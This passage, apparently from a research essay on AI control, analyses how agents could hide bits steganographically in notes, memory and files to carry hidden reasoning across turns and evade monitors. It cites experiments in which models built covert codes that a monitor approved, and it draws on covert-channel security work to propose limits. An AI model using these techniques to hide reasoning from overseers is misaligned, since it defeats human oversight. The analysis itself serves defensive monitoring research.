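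*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested what models lose when their traces are discarded. A model had to think of a word and respond to guesses for four turns. The researchers then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the word, and in the others they asked about five candidates that all fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four open models passed 2% to 12% of games without their earlier traces, and 82% to 98% when they could reread them. Memory tools that stored the visible conversation didn't help, because the word had never appeared in it. A private note that the model rewrote every turn raised the pass rate to between 76% and 100% in one version. Such notes typically took fewer than 100 tokens.

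Baldelli and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot reliably stick to a secret word if it sees only the public conversation and more than one word fits that conversation. But their proof assumes that the rules of the game completely determine each reply. In ordinary conversation a model chooses its own wording, so it could in principle hide the word in its first reply and read it back later. Hiding one of 50,000 possible words this way would take 15.6 bits.

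Discarding traces therefore leaves hidden bits in the other text the agent writes and later rereads, including answers, notes, code and search queries that a tool repeats in its output. Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) found in *StegoMemory* that hidden text can survive in an agent's long-term memory, and that most of the loss happens when the software writes the memory. An agent that summarises its own work can also copy a hidden result into the summary, whereas a summary by a trusted model is a form of rewriting.

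### A thousand turns compared with one long trace

The table compares a single trace of 500,000 tokens with an agent that works for 1,000 turns of 500 tokens each. The hidden computation is assumed to have a 10-bit state and advance eight steps per forward pass. As before, unaltered text carries 1.24 bits per token and rewritten text carries 0.012. In the third row, each turn ends with a 50-token note that replaces the previous one, and the software discards everything else.

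| Arrangement | Hidden bits readable at the end, unaltered | Longest hidden computation, unaltered | Hidden bits readable at the end, rewritten | Longest hidden computation, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace of 500,000 tokens | 620,000 | 496,008 steps | 6,000 | 4,808 steps |
| 1,000 turns, all text kept | 620,000 | 496,008 steps | 6,000 | 4,808 steps |
| 1,000 turns, only the latest note kept | 682 | 496,008 steps | 6.6 | 8 steps |
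| 1,000 turns, nothing kept | 620 | 504 steps | 6 | 8 steps |

Dividing the work into short turns makes no difference if the agent can still read all the text from earlier turns. If it can read none of that text, it has to restart the hidden computation in every turn and never gets beyond 504 steps.

An agent that sees only its latest note can read about a thousandth as many hidden bits as one that sees the full text, but it can complete just as many steps. This is because a serial computation needs only its current state to continue, and a 50-token note can hold six times as many hidden bits as that state requires. Rewriting the text prevents the agent from continuing the computation this way, because a rewritten note carries only 0.6 hidden bits.

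These figures are upper limits, and the models that Schulz and colleagues tested fell far short of them. Errors also matter more over many turns. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that 1,000 in a row succeed is about 0.004%. An agent with spare bits could guard against this by storing the state several times.

### Whether a later turn can read the code

Hidden bits in a file are useful only if the model can decode them in a later turn. For very short messages, shared training may be enough to make this possible. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) had a model describe two words, one of them a secret target, and asked a separate copy to identify the target from the descriptions. The copies had no shared memory or agreed code. A pair of words counted as a success only if the second copy was right both when the first word was the target and when the second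 was, which happens 25% of the time by guessing.

When the writers had to avoid obvious signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with 92% of the pairs and the other six models with 5% to 64%. A pair counted as a failure if a third model detected an explicit marker, but that model read the text casually and did not search for codes. Communication generally worked better between copies of the same model than between models from different families.

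Agents can also develop a code as they work. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), one agent had to summarise a public report for another while keeping confidential a finding with four possible values. After each message, the second agent acted on its guess of the finding, and both agents learned whether the guess was right. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, accuracy rose from chance to 98.8% over 60 rounds, and a monitor approved all the final messages. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, that is about 1.9 bits per message. Only two of the five models tested as writers did this reliably.

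The same messages were almost useless without the history: a reader got 26% right without it and 96% right with just the last eight rounds. Saved text can therefore preserve both a code and the bits written in it, and a monitor that reads each message separately has neither the code nor the bits. Both studies tested hidden messaging, so they don't show that an agent could continue a calculation this way.

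### Fifty years of limiting leaks

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a similar problem in computer security, where a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. A program with memory could collect the data and hand it over the next time its owner called it. Lampson therefore required a confined program to be memoryless, which for an agent would mean keeping nothing between turns.

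Lampson also listed less obvious leaks. The program could encode data in its bill, or in how heavily it used the computer, which another program could measure. Limiting the form of the bill could cut the leak through the bill to "a few bits or tens of bits". To close such channels completely, the customer would have to determine everything that went into them. For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the easier option of limiting the channels' capacity.

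The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, applied this idea by setting numerical thresholds. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats a hidden channel as high-capacity if it carries more than 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considers channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, because closing them could slow the system for legitimate users. The guideline recommends that systems be able to audit channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

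A limit on the rate of hidden bits does little to limit their total. Suppose the agent writes 50 tokens per second. With rewriting, its text carries 0.6 hidden bits per second, which would usually be acceptable under the Orange Book. But at that speed, 1,000 turns take less than three hours and carry 6,000 hidden bits, enough to store a 10-bit state 600 times.

### The small message criterion

Even a very low rate can be enough for a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, use "capacity" for the highest rate a channel can sustain over very long messages, and show that a channel with zero capacity can still be dangerous. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

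n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which approaches zero as n grows. Yet a message of four bits arrives without error after 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" for use alongside capacity. It defines tolerable leakage by the length of the message, the time it takes, and how accurately it arrives. For an agent, an overseer would have to specify how many hidden bits may pass between turns, over how many turns, and with what reliability. The flattery experiment needed at most 4.2 bits, so a very low average leakage over a long task would not rule out a message of that size.

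They also show that adding noise to a channel delays honest users. In their database example, a program with access to secrets can signal to an outsider by voting to block the outsider's updates. The system can obscure the signal by making every user block updates at random. With 13 other users and a 10% chance that each blocks an update, capacity in their model falls from 1 bit per vote to about 0.15. An honest user then waits almost five times as long for an update to go through, but a 10-bit message still needs only about 70 votes.

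### What changes when the sender is also the receiver

Lampson's program has to get information out to its owner, so a customer can look for every route out of the system. An agent only needs to pass information to its own later turns, through notes and files that its honest work requires, so cutting off those routes would also stop that work.

The harm also differs from that in Lampson's case, where the data are secret and an overseer can compare the size of the leak with the size of the secret, such as a 128-bit key. An agent's hidden state may follow entirely from a prompt the overseer has already read, so the danger is what the agent can compute with that state.

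Timing should matter less for an agent than it did in the systems Lampson considered, because a model reads tokens and doesn't normally observe how long its earlier turns took unless the software adds timestamps to tool outputs. Lampson's warning about storage still applies. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and an agent with access to a file system and the web has many places to leave text.

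### Spreading a message and pooling the evidence

An agent with 1,000 turns could hide so little in each turn's reasoning trace that no single trace would look suspicious. Ker studied this strategy in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, using the example of a criminal who hides data across a large collection of pictures. The police have a detector that is unreliable on single pictures, but they can combine its results for the whole collection.

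Suppose the suspicion scores of traces without hidden content average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and hidden content raises the average by 0.1. A single score then gives almost no evidence of whether a trace has hidden content. But the average of 1,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the same rise is more than three standard deviations and would be easy to detect.

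Ker found that the best way to hide a message across many pictures depends on how the police combine the pictures' scores. If they only count how many pictures score above zero, the criminal should fill a few pictures completely and leave the others alone, because a very high score counts no more than a slightly positive one. If they average the scores, it makes no difference how he divides the message. Against a more sophisticated statistical test, he should spread a very small message thinly and concentrate a larger one. An agent could likewise do all its hidden reasoning in a few turns, so an overseer should check for extreme scores as well as a raised average.

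In most of the cases Ker analysed, the total amount the criminal can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of pictures, so with a hundred times as many pictures he can hide only a tenth as much in each. In Ker's experiments with photographs, pooled detection worked poorly when the message used 1% of the capacity of 10 pictures or 0.1% of the capacity of 1,000, but it improved rapidly with more pictures.

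Pooling also magnifies any systematic error in the detector. For some kinds of picture, Ker's detector gave estimates of 0.5% of capacity or more when there was no hidden data. Over a large collection, such a bias looks the same as a message spread evenly across every picture. Ker could largely remove it by calibrating the detector on innocent pictures of the right kind, but nobody has a reliable collection of innocent reasoning traces. In the example above, a model that hid nothing but whose style scored 0.1 too high would trigger the same alarm as one with hidden content.

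As with a single trace, the square-root limit would not restrict a model that imitated innocent writing perfectly, because a pooled detector would have no evidence to add up. Pooling is still worthwhile because imitation may be imperfect and pooling hinders honest work very little. Overseers can keep a full record of traces to pool even if the agent can't reread them.

### The quantity to limit

For an agent, the cap on each trace has to be combined with a limit on the hidden bits that later turns can read. Let R be the number of tokens of its own earlier text that the agent can reread in a new turn, including notes, code and repeated queries. Let q be the number of hidden bits per token in that text, and b the size of the state in bits. The agent cannot hand over a complete hidden state if

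q × R < b.

A 10-bit state fits into 834 tokens of retained text at 0.012 bits per token, or about 180 tokens at the higher rate that survived rewriting in Shportko's test. A coding agent will probably need to keep far more of its earlier text than either amount. An agent that can reread a hundred short notes can spread the state across them, so the limit applies to all the retained text together.

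Restricting the form of the notes would allow a firmer limit, much as Lampson suggested for bills. If an agent can pass on only eight yes-or-no answers, and each set replaces the last, at most 8 bits can pass from one turn to the next, however the agent encodes them. This could work for routine tasks with a few standard outcomes, but not for an agent that writes software, which has to pass on the software itself.
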